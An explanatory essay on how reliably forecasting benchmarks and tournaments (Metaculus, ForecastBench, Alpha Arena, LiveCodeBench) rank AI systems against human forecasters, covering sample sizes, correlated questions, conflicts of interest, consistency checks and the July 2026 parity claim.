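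For AI benchmarks, the most obvious insiders are the AI companies. One question in Metaculus's spring tournament was about OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing, and some OpenAI employees must have known far more about those plans than any contestant did. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the tournament's entrants free access to models. Metaculus's account of the tournament contains no sign that anyone exploited such knowledge, and a public OpenAI model would have it only if someone had trained the model on internal plans or included them in a prompt.

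The conflict is more direct when a company enters its own system. The Forecasting Research Institute reports entries from both xAI and Google DeepMind on ForecastBench. If a question concerned the release date of Grok or Gemini, its developer would know the schedule and could even move the date. One such question would barely change the developer's average score. But if an entrant answered ten out of 250 market questions with certainty, where an outsider could expect to score 0.16 on each, its average would improve by 0.0064, which is more than a third of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

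Contests sometimes give entrants influence over the events they forecast. Metaculus lists itself among the spring tournament's topics, and the answer to its question about how its own bots would do in a forecasting cup depended partly on the other competitors. A developer with a bot in both contests could have made it perform worse in the cup to influence the answer. That would rarely be worth the trouble, since the main spring tournament had a prize pool of only $50,000 for more than a hundred bots.

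A forecast can also change the outcome if people act on it. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of Ebola, where different forecasts may prompt different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths. If a forecaster warns that an outbreak is 80% likely to spread, and the warning brings in enough doctors to stop it, she gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though her forecast was useful. This is unlikely to affect current benchmarks much, because few officials act on a leaderboard entry, but it could matter more if governments start to rely on top-ranked systems.

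Organisers can deal with most conflicts of interest by asking entrants to declare them and leaving out those entrants' scores on the affected questions. Removing all questions about AI companies for everybody would be simpler, but the benchmark would lose some of its most useful evidence, because these questions also test forecasts of AI progress, an area where even the best forecasters have done badly.

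## How many questions a ranking needs

Even with honest entrants and correctly recorded outcomes, a contest can rank the wrong forecaster first, because luck takes many questions to average out. One event is very little evidence about a probability. Suppose one forecaster says 70%, another says 60%, and one of them is exactly right. If the event happens, it was only 1.17 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Someone who initially had no idea which forecaster was right should now give the first a 54% chance of being right. Reaching 95% confidence in the right forecaster would typically take 130 to 140 such questions.

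Sharper disagreements provide more evidence per question, but they also let a single outcome dominate an average. When an event happens, Metaculus calculates the head-to-head score as

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' forecast / Pros' forecast)

When the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities each side gave to "no". In one case Metaculus highlights, the bots gave a 62% chance that China's youth unemployment rate would exceed 18% in August 2024, and the Pros gave 6%. It did, so the bots gained 234 points. Over 99 questions, that one result would move the average by 2.4 points, nearly twice the Pros' winning margin in spring 2026.

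A large gain doesn't always go to the better forecaster. In late 2024 the Pros gave Nvidia a 72% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company. The leading bot gave it 3%, apparently because it used a value of $1.2 trillion for the company when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points.

### The standard error and the sample size

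When two forecasters answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each question, which removes much of the luck they share. The standard error measures how far the average of these differences would typically stray from its long-run value by chance:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the per-question differences, and *n* is the number of independent questions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

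In the spring 2026 tournament, the team of ten bots scored −1.25 against the ten Pros on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points each way, so the standard error was about 1.8 and *s*, the standard deviation across questions, was about 18, many times the average gap of 1.25 points.

The usual formula for planning a test gives the number of questions needed to detect a true gap of size δ:

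*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / δ)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For a gap of 1.25 points and a standard deviation of 18.15, the test needs about 1,650 questions. That is nearly 17 tournaments the size of the spring one, or more than five years of testing at three a year, and the bots would have changed completely by then. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting such a gap was only about one in ten.

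The number of questions rises with the square of the precision required, as this table shows for the spring's standard deviation. The last column converts each gap into an equivalent error on events that are really coin flips:

| True gap, in points | Questions for 80% power | Equivalent error on 50% events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 21 percentage points |
| 5 | 103 | 15 percentage points |
| 2.5 | 414 | 11 percentage points |
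| 1.25 | 1,650 | 8 percentage points |
| 0.26 | 38,000 | 4 percentage points |

A tournament with about 100 questions can thus detect a five-point gap fairly reliably, but not a two-point gap. Five points is a sizable difference. A forecaster would lose that much by randomly saying 35% or 65% for every coin flip instead of 50%.

These formulas work best when scores follow a bell curve, but head-to-head scores have more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, which set out the method in 2024, therefore compared the ordinary interval with one from bootstrapping, the random resampling that Dominus also used. For one bot with a full record, the ordinary interval ran from −14 to 28 and the bootstrap interval from −8 to 20. For a bot with the equivalent of only five questions, the intervals were −115 to 130 and −4 to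 10. The bootstrap only reuses observed scores, so it can't account for a very bad score if none of the five was very bad. Metaculus chose the ordinary method because it was more cautious.

### When 99 questions are worth fewer

The *n* in these formulas counts independent questions, but many questions in a tournament share a cause. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox by the end of the year. The answers all depended on how far the virus spread, so if the bots gave higher probabilities than the Pros did, they would gain or lose on most of the 15 questions together.

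When questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have an average correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The 15 mpox questions count as 15 independent questions if they are uncorrelated, about two if their correlation is 0.5, and one if it is perfect.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, so Metaculus proposed a rule of thumb. Each of *N* logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 64 as about six. The 15 mpox questions would count as 3.75 under this rule, equivalent to assuming a correlation of about 0.2. A repeated question gets a weight of one half, then one third, and so on. Metaculus concedes the weights are partly subjective but argues they are better than treating related questions as independent.

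The weights can change a ranking substantially. Partway through the 2024 tournament, they lifted one of Metaculus's own bots from 13th place to 6th, mainly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. But in spring 2026, with nearly 300 scored questions, dropping the weights would only have swapped the bots in eighth and tenth place.

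The questions that Metaculus shares with the Pros all have a weight of 1, however, so the published spring interval does not account for correlation. Even a very weak correlation matters if it holds between every pair of questions, as it might when a war or a financial crisis affects a whole season. With ρ at only 0.01 across all 99 questions, the effective sample is 50, and the interval widens to roughly −6.4 to 3.9. Organisers need more seasons as well as more questions, because at that correlation the effective sample from a single season could never exceed 100, however many questions they added.

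### Six comparisons between bots and Pros

Metaculus has published six comparisons, each with a team of ten Pros. The Pros had up to three days for each question and, since at least 2025, could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus picks the bot team using results on questions the Pros did not answer, because picking it on the shared questions would reward luck. If all 173 bots in the spring tournament had been equally good, with independent luck, the ten with the highest scores on 99 questions would still have looked about six points better than they were.

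| Season | Bot team | Head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 9 bots | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | 1 bot | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | 10 bots | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 10 bots | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 bots | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 bots | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

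The first row comes from Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, which used 113 shared questions. The next four comparisons each used between 93 and 99, counting the late 2024 questions by weight. The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935, far from statistical significance. The summer interval in the table follows from that p-value and the score.

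The standard error of a change in score between two seasons is the square root of the sum of the two seasons' squared standard errors. The bots gained 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, with a standard error of 4.7. That gain is four standard errors, far too large to be chance. None of the other changes between consecutive comparisons is much more than one standard error, including the apparent decline from −8.9 to −17.7. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change from spring to summer.

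The first four results are compatible with a constant true score of about −15, as Metaculus pointed out at the time. Comparing spring 2026 with late 2024 alone would not show a statistically clear improvement, because the late 2024 score was too imprecise. Comparing spring 2026 with all four early results together gives much stronger evidence of progress.

The test also changed over the series. The 2024 questions were all yes-or-no, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, which may explain part of the drop. The Pros may also have improved as they learned to work as a team. A simple bot running GPT-4o, which Metaculus kept nearly unchanged as a control, fell from 4th of 55 bots in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. This suggests that rival bots were improving even while the bot team's score against the Pros was not.

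The standard deviation of the scores per question also fell, from between about 42 and 57 in the first four comparisons to 18 in spring 2026, presumably because bots and Pros disagreed less sharply. At a standard deviation of 50, detecting a gap of 1.25 points would have taken more than 12,000 questions.

### No clear difference is not equality

Metaculus wrote of its late 2024 results that the Pros had done better, but "not with statistical significance". One reader commented that they had skimmed this and concluded that bots were almost as good as Pros, and realised only on a careful second reading that the result didn't mean that. The interval included a true deficit of nearly 19 points for the bots. In the next tournament the Pros won clearly.

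The same caution applies to the much closer results of 2026. Metaculus warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The summer score was closer to zero, but its standard error was larger, at about 3.2 against 1.8 in the spring, so it is weaker evidence that the two teams are equal.

An evaluator who wants to show equality has to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. The spring result passes with a margin of five points either way but fails with three, and the summer result fails with both. Assuming the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining the results gives a score of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That interval rules out deficits close to those of 2025 but is consistent with a modest advantage for either side.

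Public descriptions are often less careful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said people and AI systems were in a "statistical dead heat" after an AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. De Neufville (2026) explained in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" on ForecastBench, where the human forecasts date from 2024, means the two are statistically indistinguishable. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. A finding that two groups are statistically indistinguishable can't establish that claim, though it may well be true.

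Individual rankings still favour the Pros, though less than before. All ten Pros finished above every bot in the second quarter of 2025, and nine of the ten did so in spring 2026. Wilson reports that four of the ten did so in the summer. Pros took six of the top ten places in that ranking, down from nine. However, the leading entrants are so close that small changes in score can move several of them. In the spring, seven Pros had averages between 22 and 24.1, with intervals about 12 to 16 points wide.

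Counting the questions each side won would have favoured the Pros more strongly in the spring match. They beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of 99, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the questions were independent and each equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. This doesn't prove that the Pros were more accurate overall, because a forecaster who says 97% beats one who says 94% every time the event happens, even if 94% is the true probability. The conclusion can depend heavily on the measure, which Metaculus gave as a reason for fixing the method before collecting any data.

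### Adding up scores or averaging them

Tournament organisers also have to decide how to rank entrants who answered different numbers of questions. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores. An average forecast adds 0 to that sum, the same as a skipped question.

In the spring, two bots had averages high enough for the top five but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 scored questions, and finished 41st and 21st. The winner's scores had a standard deviation of about 32 per question, which implies a margin of error of about nine points after 51 questions and under four after 288. With more than a hundred bots, some that answer few questions are likely to have very high averages by luck.

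Adding up scores has the opposite fault, because it penalises a good forecaster who enters late or whose software fails. On the 99 questions shared with the Pros, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16, which would have put it fifth among all the people and bots in the top 20. It had answered only 71 questions, so it came 15th by total. According to Metaculus, the developer of another bot estimated that missing ten questions had lost the bot about 150 points, which is close to the 149-point gap between first and second place in the spring tournament.

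In late 2024 Metaculus used a compromise to choose its bot team, ranking bots by the lower end of the 95% interval around their average score. This penalizes a bot that answered few questions, because its interval is wide, but it doesn't deduct points for every question the bot missed. Reranking the spring's top ten this way leaves the first three places unchanged and moves Preseen-Chestnut from fifth to fourth.

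None of these methods can make a ranking more precise than the data allow. The top ten bots' averages ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and their intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten stood out clearly from the others, so a company choosing between the first and sixth bots would learn little from their positions.

### What pooling ten bots changes

The score of −1.25 came from a team of bots rather than a single system. The leading bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in the spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of four did best, but Metaculus cautions that differences among the small teams were mostly noise. Performance declined as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

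Pooling helps because different bots make different mistakes, and one bot's wild guess or gamble barely affects the median. It helps less when the bots make the same mistakes. The formula for correlated questions also applies to bots, at least for a simple average. If the errors of ten equally good bots have a correlation of 0.8, the team is equivalent to only about 1.2 independent bots. The correlation may well be high, since nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered Metaculus's survey said they used GPT-5.4. A larger team also has to include weaker bots, and at some point their errors outweigh the benefit of more varied forecasts.

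The late 2024 "team" was a single bot because the rules then set the team's size by results on the separate questions. The leading bot scored 29.0 on those questions, against 26.3 for the median of the top ten. Metaculus has used a fixed team of ten since early 2025, which removes one way for luck to affect the comparison. But as a result, the −8.9 from late 2024 is the score of one software engineer's bot, while the later scores are for pooled forecasts.

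### Nine multiple-choice questions

The overall spring score is imprecise, and the scores for subsets of its questions are much less precise. The bots scored −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions. If their scores varied as much on those questions as on the rest, the 95% interval would run from about −19 to 9. A single answer could have produced the whole deficit, since the bots would have scored about −5 if they had matched the Pros on eight questions and given the correct option a 32% probability on the ninth, where the Pros gave it 50%.

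Earlier tournaments provide a partial check:

| Question type | January–March 2025 | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Numeric | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.47 |
| Multiple-choice | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.02 |

The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in all three tournaments. Their deficits were large in both the first tournament, which had 24 such questions, and the second, which had 17, so the weakness was probably real in 2025. Their numeric results were less consistent, slightly better than their yes-or-no results in the first tournament, worse in the second and better again in the third. The spring result alone is not enough to conclude that bots have overtaken Pros on numeric questions.

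The risk of a false discovery grows with the number of subgroups tested. Metaculus lists 17 topics for the tournament, or about six shared questions per topic. If bots and Pros were equally good at everything, testing each topic separately at the usual 5% level would give a 58% chance of at least one false discovery. In its survey of bot developers, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, such as the choice of model. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

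### Seventeen days of trading

Live contests in financial markets can look more decisive because they end with a sum of money. The research firm Nof1 ran one called Alpha Arena in October 2025, giving six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* presented it as an alternative to fixed benchmarks, which models can memorise. These were the balances after 17 days, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

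| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reported that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, while ForkLog's figure implies a 59% loss, but both named Qwen as the winner. The organiser said Qwen had "pulled ahead at the very end", so another model might have won if the contest had ended a few days earlier.

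The sample is much smaller than the number of trades suggests, because all six models were trading in the same volatile market over the same 17 days. Suppose a trader's expected yearly profit equals the standard deviation of her yearly profits, which would be an excellent record. By the formula above for forecasting questions, she would need to trade for nearly eight years to have an 80% chance of showing that her profit wasn't luck.

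A separate experiment casts further doubt on Alpha Arena's ranking. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reported on models trading in live currency markets. Qwen again did best, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek, the runner-up in Alpha Arena, did worst, losing 15.1%. The markets were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, and Qwen's second win is slight evidence in its favour. The heavy losses in Alpha Arena are easier to interpret than the ranking, because a model that lost more than half its money in 17 days was taking enormous risks, whether or not it was good at picking trades.

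## Waiting for outcomes and comparing with old human forecasts

A forecast can't receive its final score until its question resolves, so even a benchmark with plenty of questions can produce its ranking too late. When Bastani and colleagues published ForecastBench's standings in October 2025, the best AI system was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. GPT-5 had first taken part on 31 August but would not appear in the standings until 20 October.

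A 50-day wait is long in this field. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so the wait uses up more than a quarter of a specialist's lead. It also slows development, because a team that waits to find out whether a new prompt helped before trying its next idea can test about seven ideas a year. Backtesting would give an answer much sooner, but leaks could easily hide the effect of a small change.

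Slow feedback also favours short-term forecasts. A developer may have replaced its model by the time a six-month forecast can be scored, so it has little commercial reason to improve such forecasts.

### What a 50-day wait buys

ForecastBench publishes earlier results on a preliminary leaderboard. A system joins it after about ten days, once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved. Market questions don't count.

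On day ten the system has at most 250 resolved forecasts. If it enters every fortnightly round, about 1,500 will have come due by day 50, made up of 7-day forecasts from four rounds and 30-day forecasts from two. If these forecasts were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.4 times smaller than on day ten, but the real gain is smaller because many questions concern the same data series. The longer wait also gives some market questions time to resolve.

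The Forecasting Research Institute chose a 50-day wait after studying how quickly rankings settle. According to Dominus, the study found that the stability of the market rankings levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9 (apparently a correlation between earlier and later rankings). About 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days stay there. On a leaderboard of 100 models, seven or eight of the top 25 would therefore drop out of that group later.

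The top of the preliminary leaderboard can change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called the early result "noise in a small sample". The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless considers early rankings robust. In July it reported that 17 entries on the same leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters, and the top three were from a company called Torchcast.

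These two views are compatible because a ranking can be stable overall while systems with nearly equal scores keep changing places. In March, the superforecasters' score was among such a group. The March result also looks premature rather than wrong, since the Institute says that in May AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

One alternative to waiting for outcomes is to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

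If the model had to trade at its own probabilities, someone could sell it two contracts for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, because only one party can win. Traders call this guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents arbitrage.

Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this idea, so that they can measure different kinds of contradiction on one scale. Leaving third parties aside, a trader does best against the two 60% forecasts by moving both to 50%. If the Democrats win, the trader loses on the first forecast and gains more on the second:

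ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04

If a model gives one party a 50% chance of winning and the other 60%, someone betting against both forecasts makes the same profit whichever party wins. That profit is about 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the checks in which it had to forecast both an event and its opposite.

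Contradictions always make forecasts slightly less accurate. The two 60% forecasts get an average Brier score of 0.26 whoever wins, while two 50% forecasts would get 0.25. But consistency doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A model that gave the losing party a 90% chance and the winner 10% would be consistent and still score 0.81.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, using past questions that had resolved after the models' training cutoffs. Some questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, and others from news articles. On the platform questions, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how they measured inconsistency. On the news questions, it was 0.49 or 0.66. The correlation between the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, and their Brier scores was 0.55 on the platform questions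 and 0.38 on the news questions.

Consistency was therefore a somewhat better guide than general ability, but the comparison included only about a dozen forecasters, and several were the same model with a different prompt. The most useful check was that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate.

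One possible reason is that the conditional check is harder to pass with uninformed forecasts. A model that always forecasts 50% gives consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite, but it fails the conditional check because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, found a similar pattern in 2026 with nine newer agents. The most consistent agent's forecasts had to change by an average of 0.96 points per question to fit together, compared with 2.04 for the least consistent agent. These two agents were also the most and least accurate, respectively, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine was 0.85. FutureSearch argues that once an agent's individual forecasts are reasonable, most of what remains to get right is making them consistent with each other.

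That argument would be more convincing if making a forecaster more consistent also made it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini by generating related questions and adjusting its answers to agree better. This made the model more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. Consistency is therefore useful for roughly comparing existing models, but developers who make a system more consistent can't assume that its forecasts have improved.

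The method is most valuable for distant events, because forecasts of them can't yet be scored any other way. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

### Shorter questions and shorter contests

Organisers can also ask questions that resolve sooner. A benchmark of day-ahead electricity prices has outcomes within a day or two, but there is little reason to expect its best system to forecast elections well. Even within one data series, short-range and long-range forecasts may require different skills. The latest value is often a good forecast for a week ahead, but forecasting a year ahead depends more on understanding what drives the series.

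ForecastBench could test whether models that are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones, because models answer the same dataset question at up to eight horizons. Its organisers could compare how models rank on the 7-day forecasts with how they rank on the 180-day forecasts. The stability analysis instead measures how much a ranking changes as more outcomes arrive.

The two-week MiniBench gives developers results much sooner than the four-month seasonal tournament, but Metaculus's overview of both contests doesn't report whether MiniBench results predict later accuracy. With about 60 questions per contest, they can't predict it very precisely. If scores vary as much as the spring 2026 winner's did, the margin of error on a bot's average is about eight points, while the averages of the spring's top ten bots spanned less than six. Entering an unchanged bot in all 26 contests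 in a year could reduce the margin to under two points, but the developer would have to wait the full year for that result.

Short contests quickly show whether a bot works. Metaculus mentions a developer who lost about $500 in prize money because of an undetected bug that affected a rare question format. But if a format makes up one question in 100, a 60-question contest has a 55% chance of not including it.

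The longer tournament has a different weakness because developers may join at any time and improve their bots during the season. A final score can therefore combine results from several versions of a bot, none of which answered all the questions.

### The parity claim of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity with superforecasters" on ForecastBench. It named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The accompanying table, which de Neufville reproduces, still had the superforecasters in the top row.

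The Institute gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Each is roughly the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least as much as they did if they and that system were equally accurate. None is close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

How strongly this supports parity depends on the uncertainty in the gap. Suppose the gap's standard error is 0.01 Brier points, about the uncertainty in the superforecasters' own score in the first results from Karger and colleagues. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 would then mean that its system trailed by about 0.002 points, and Google DeepMind's 0.14 would mean that its system trailed by about 0.011. Bastani and colleagues had measured AI progress at about 0.016 points a year, so Google DeepMind's gap would equal about eight months of progress, and the case for parity is stronger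 for Cassi than for the others.

The same calculation helps explain why the announcement came earlier than expected. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had projected parity for November 2026, and by March 2026 the Institute's projections had moved to spring 2027. Those dates marked when the AI trend line would cross the superforecasters' score. With a standard error of 0.01, a system becomes statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters while it still trails by 0.016, about a year before the lines cross. The projections were also uncertain. Kučinskas and colleagues warned that their error margins covered only the uncertainty in fitting a straight line, not whether progress would stay linear.

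The Institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that they supported parity more than AI superiority because the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. It said the benchmark was not saturated, since AI systems may go on to exceed superforecasters.

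More outcomes could change the human score too, because more than a third of the superforecasters' 90 market questions were still open in August. Dominus notes that the 57 resolved questions together count as much toward the overall score as 521 dataset results, so each resolved market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset result.

### What the superforecasters did in 2024

Good Judgment replied on 24 July, objecting that the human side of the comparison was a "frozen July 2024 snapshot" of superforecasters "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It also cited randomised trials from the original Good Judgment Project, in which teams consistently beat individuals.

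Good Judgment's earlier statement that the superforecasters "did not work in teams" is only partly fair, because it leaves out a group stage. Karger and colleagues gave each of the 39 superforecasters 20 random questions over nine days. The forecasters worked alone at first, but about halfway through they entered the group stage, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and answer extra ones. ForecastBench then scored the group's median.

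The argument about effort is stronger. The initial assignments provided only about four forecasters per question, and extra answers raised the average to eight, with a minimum of three. Good Judgment says even its most basic jobs usually have at least 16 forecasters, along with more careful methods of combining forecasts and people assigned to challenge them. The workload was also heavy. A typical set of 20 questions would have contained about 11 dataset questions, each requiring forecasts at eight horizons. With the market questions, that made nearly 100 probabilities.

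Doubling the number of forecasters probably would not have helped much. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 16 forecasts instead of eight reduces the expected squared error by only about 6%. Better teamwork might have helped more, but nobody knows how much it would have improved these scores.

The complaint about updating is a weaker objection to the comparison. ForecastBench scores everyone on the forecast in place on the due date, so the AI systems can't revise their answers afterwards either. A contest that rewarded updating would be closer to Good Judgment's work for clients, but it wouldn't obviously favour people, because software can check the news every hour.

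The comparison may also be unfair to the models. A reader of the October 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues objected to comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one member. That objection was reasonable for GPT-4.5 but applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

### Two years between question sets

The original comparison needed no statistical adjustment, because people and models answered the same 200 questions. The superforecasters scored 0.096, the median of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Newer systems and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions, so comparing them now depends entirely on adjusting for question difficulty.

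For dataset questions, that means linking the rounds through models that took part in several of them. Each model stops counting toward the difficulty estimates a year after its training cutoff, so no single model can connect July 2024 with May 2026, when Cassi submitted its entry. If models typically join six months after their cutoff, each can link rounds for about six months, and covering the 22-month gap requires a chain of about four models.

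Random errors partly cancel along such a chain. If each of four links has an independent error of 0.004, the total error is typically about 0.008, and having many models in each link reduces it. A bias that all the models share is more serious because it accumulates. If the models' ageing knowledge makes new questions look 0.003 too hard at each link, the newest systems get 0.012 too much credit by the end of the chain. These figures are illustrative, but here the bias would exceed the gap that a p-value of 0.14 implied above.

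Market questions don't need a chain, because ForecastBench measures every forecaster against the market price. This comparison works only if markets were about as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If traders using AI have since made prices more accurate, it is harder to beat the market by as much as the superforecasters did, and the comparison underrates the new systems. If the newer questions come from less active markets with less accurate prices, the comparison overrates them.

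The Institute's simulations of difficulty adjustment don't remove this doubt. The adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, but that figure describes the whole list of forecasters and can be high even when the method puts two close rivals in the wrong order. Large differences are more reliable. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year, and it would take a much larger bias to reverse that than to swap two close rivals.

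Collecting new human forecasts avoids the problem of comparing AI with old ones. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for doing this and cited Metaculus's finding that human professionals led "by a large margin". That finding held up to mid-2025, but not in the 2026 results that Wilson reports.

### The next human round

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander, writing on 19 November after talking to people at the Institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence of parity.

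A new round would let the Institute compare human and AI forecasts on the same questions again. Some forecasts would resolve in seven days and others in 180, but if market questions resolve as slowly as those from 2024, more than a third would still be open two years later.

Good Judgment warns that another one-off exercise would only "reset the clock". The Institute could avoid this without asking for more human forecasts by splitting 200 questions into four batches of 50 and collecting human forecasts on one batch each quarter. Each batch would give a less precise comparison than a single large round, but AI forecasts would always be made within a few months of human ones.

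The organisers will also have to decide what counts as a human forecast. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their analysis. If participants may use AI in the new round, the results will show how well people forecast with its help, which is what a client of Good Judgment would want to know. To find out whether AI has caught up with unaided people, the Institute would need a second group that agreed not to use AI.

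## Rolling coding benchmarks and live contests compared with forecasting tournaments

A computer can score a coding benchmark in minutes by running each program against a set of tests, without a panel of superforecasters or a 50-day wait. Organisers who want fresh questions can take last month's programming problems and publish a ranking this month. But they lose the main protection of a forecasting tournament, which is that nobody yet knows the answers to questions about events such as next month's election. With a new programming problem, somebody already knows the solution or could work it out the same day.

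The software-repair benchmark SWE-bench and its successors turn a bug report into a task only after a developer has fixed the bug, because the organisers need the fix and its accompanying tests to grade other solutions. Most of the code is on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, where anyone can read the fix. The evaluation is therefore sound only if the model finished training before the fix appeared and can't look it up while working.

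Backtested forecasts depend on the same two conditions. But a sudden fall in coding scores at the training cutoff is better evidence that the model had memorised the earlier answers, because programming methods go out of date much more slowly than knowledge of current affairs.

### LiveCodeBench and its date windows

Such a fall made rolling benchmarks popular. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems for *LiveCodeBench* from three websites that hold regular programming contests (267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and nine from Codeforces). They labelled each problem with its contest date, from May 2023 to May 2024. The model reads the problem and writes a program, which has to give the right output on every test. For a fair score, an evaluator counts only problems from after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

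DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the company released its models. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matched its official training cutoff. LeetCode's problems had probably not become harder, because GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no sharp change over the same months. The models whose LeetCode scores fell stayed fairly steady on AtCoder, which is consistent with their training data including LeetCode's problems but not AtCoder's.

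Each monthly score is very imprecise because it covers only about 18 LeetCode problems, but a fall from 60% to almost nothing is too large to be luck. The evidence against a third model, Mistral's Codestral, is weaker. It solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. Even if those figures cover all 511 problems, the gap is slightly less than two standard errors.

Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench's easy problems with HumanEval+, a fixed set of short programming exercises. A small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Some of that drop could be because the LiveCodeBench problems are harder. But the model beat Google's Gemini Pro on HumanEval+ and did considerably worse than Gemini Pro on LiveCodeBench, and a difference in difficulty alone shouldn't reverse their order.

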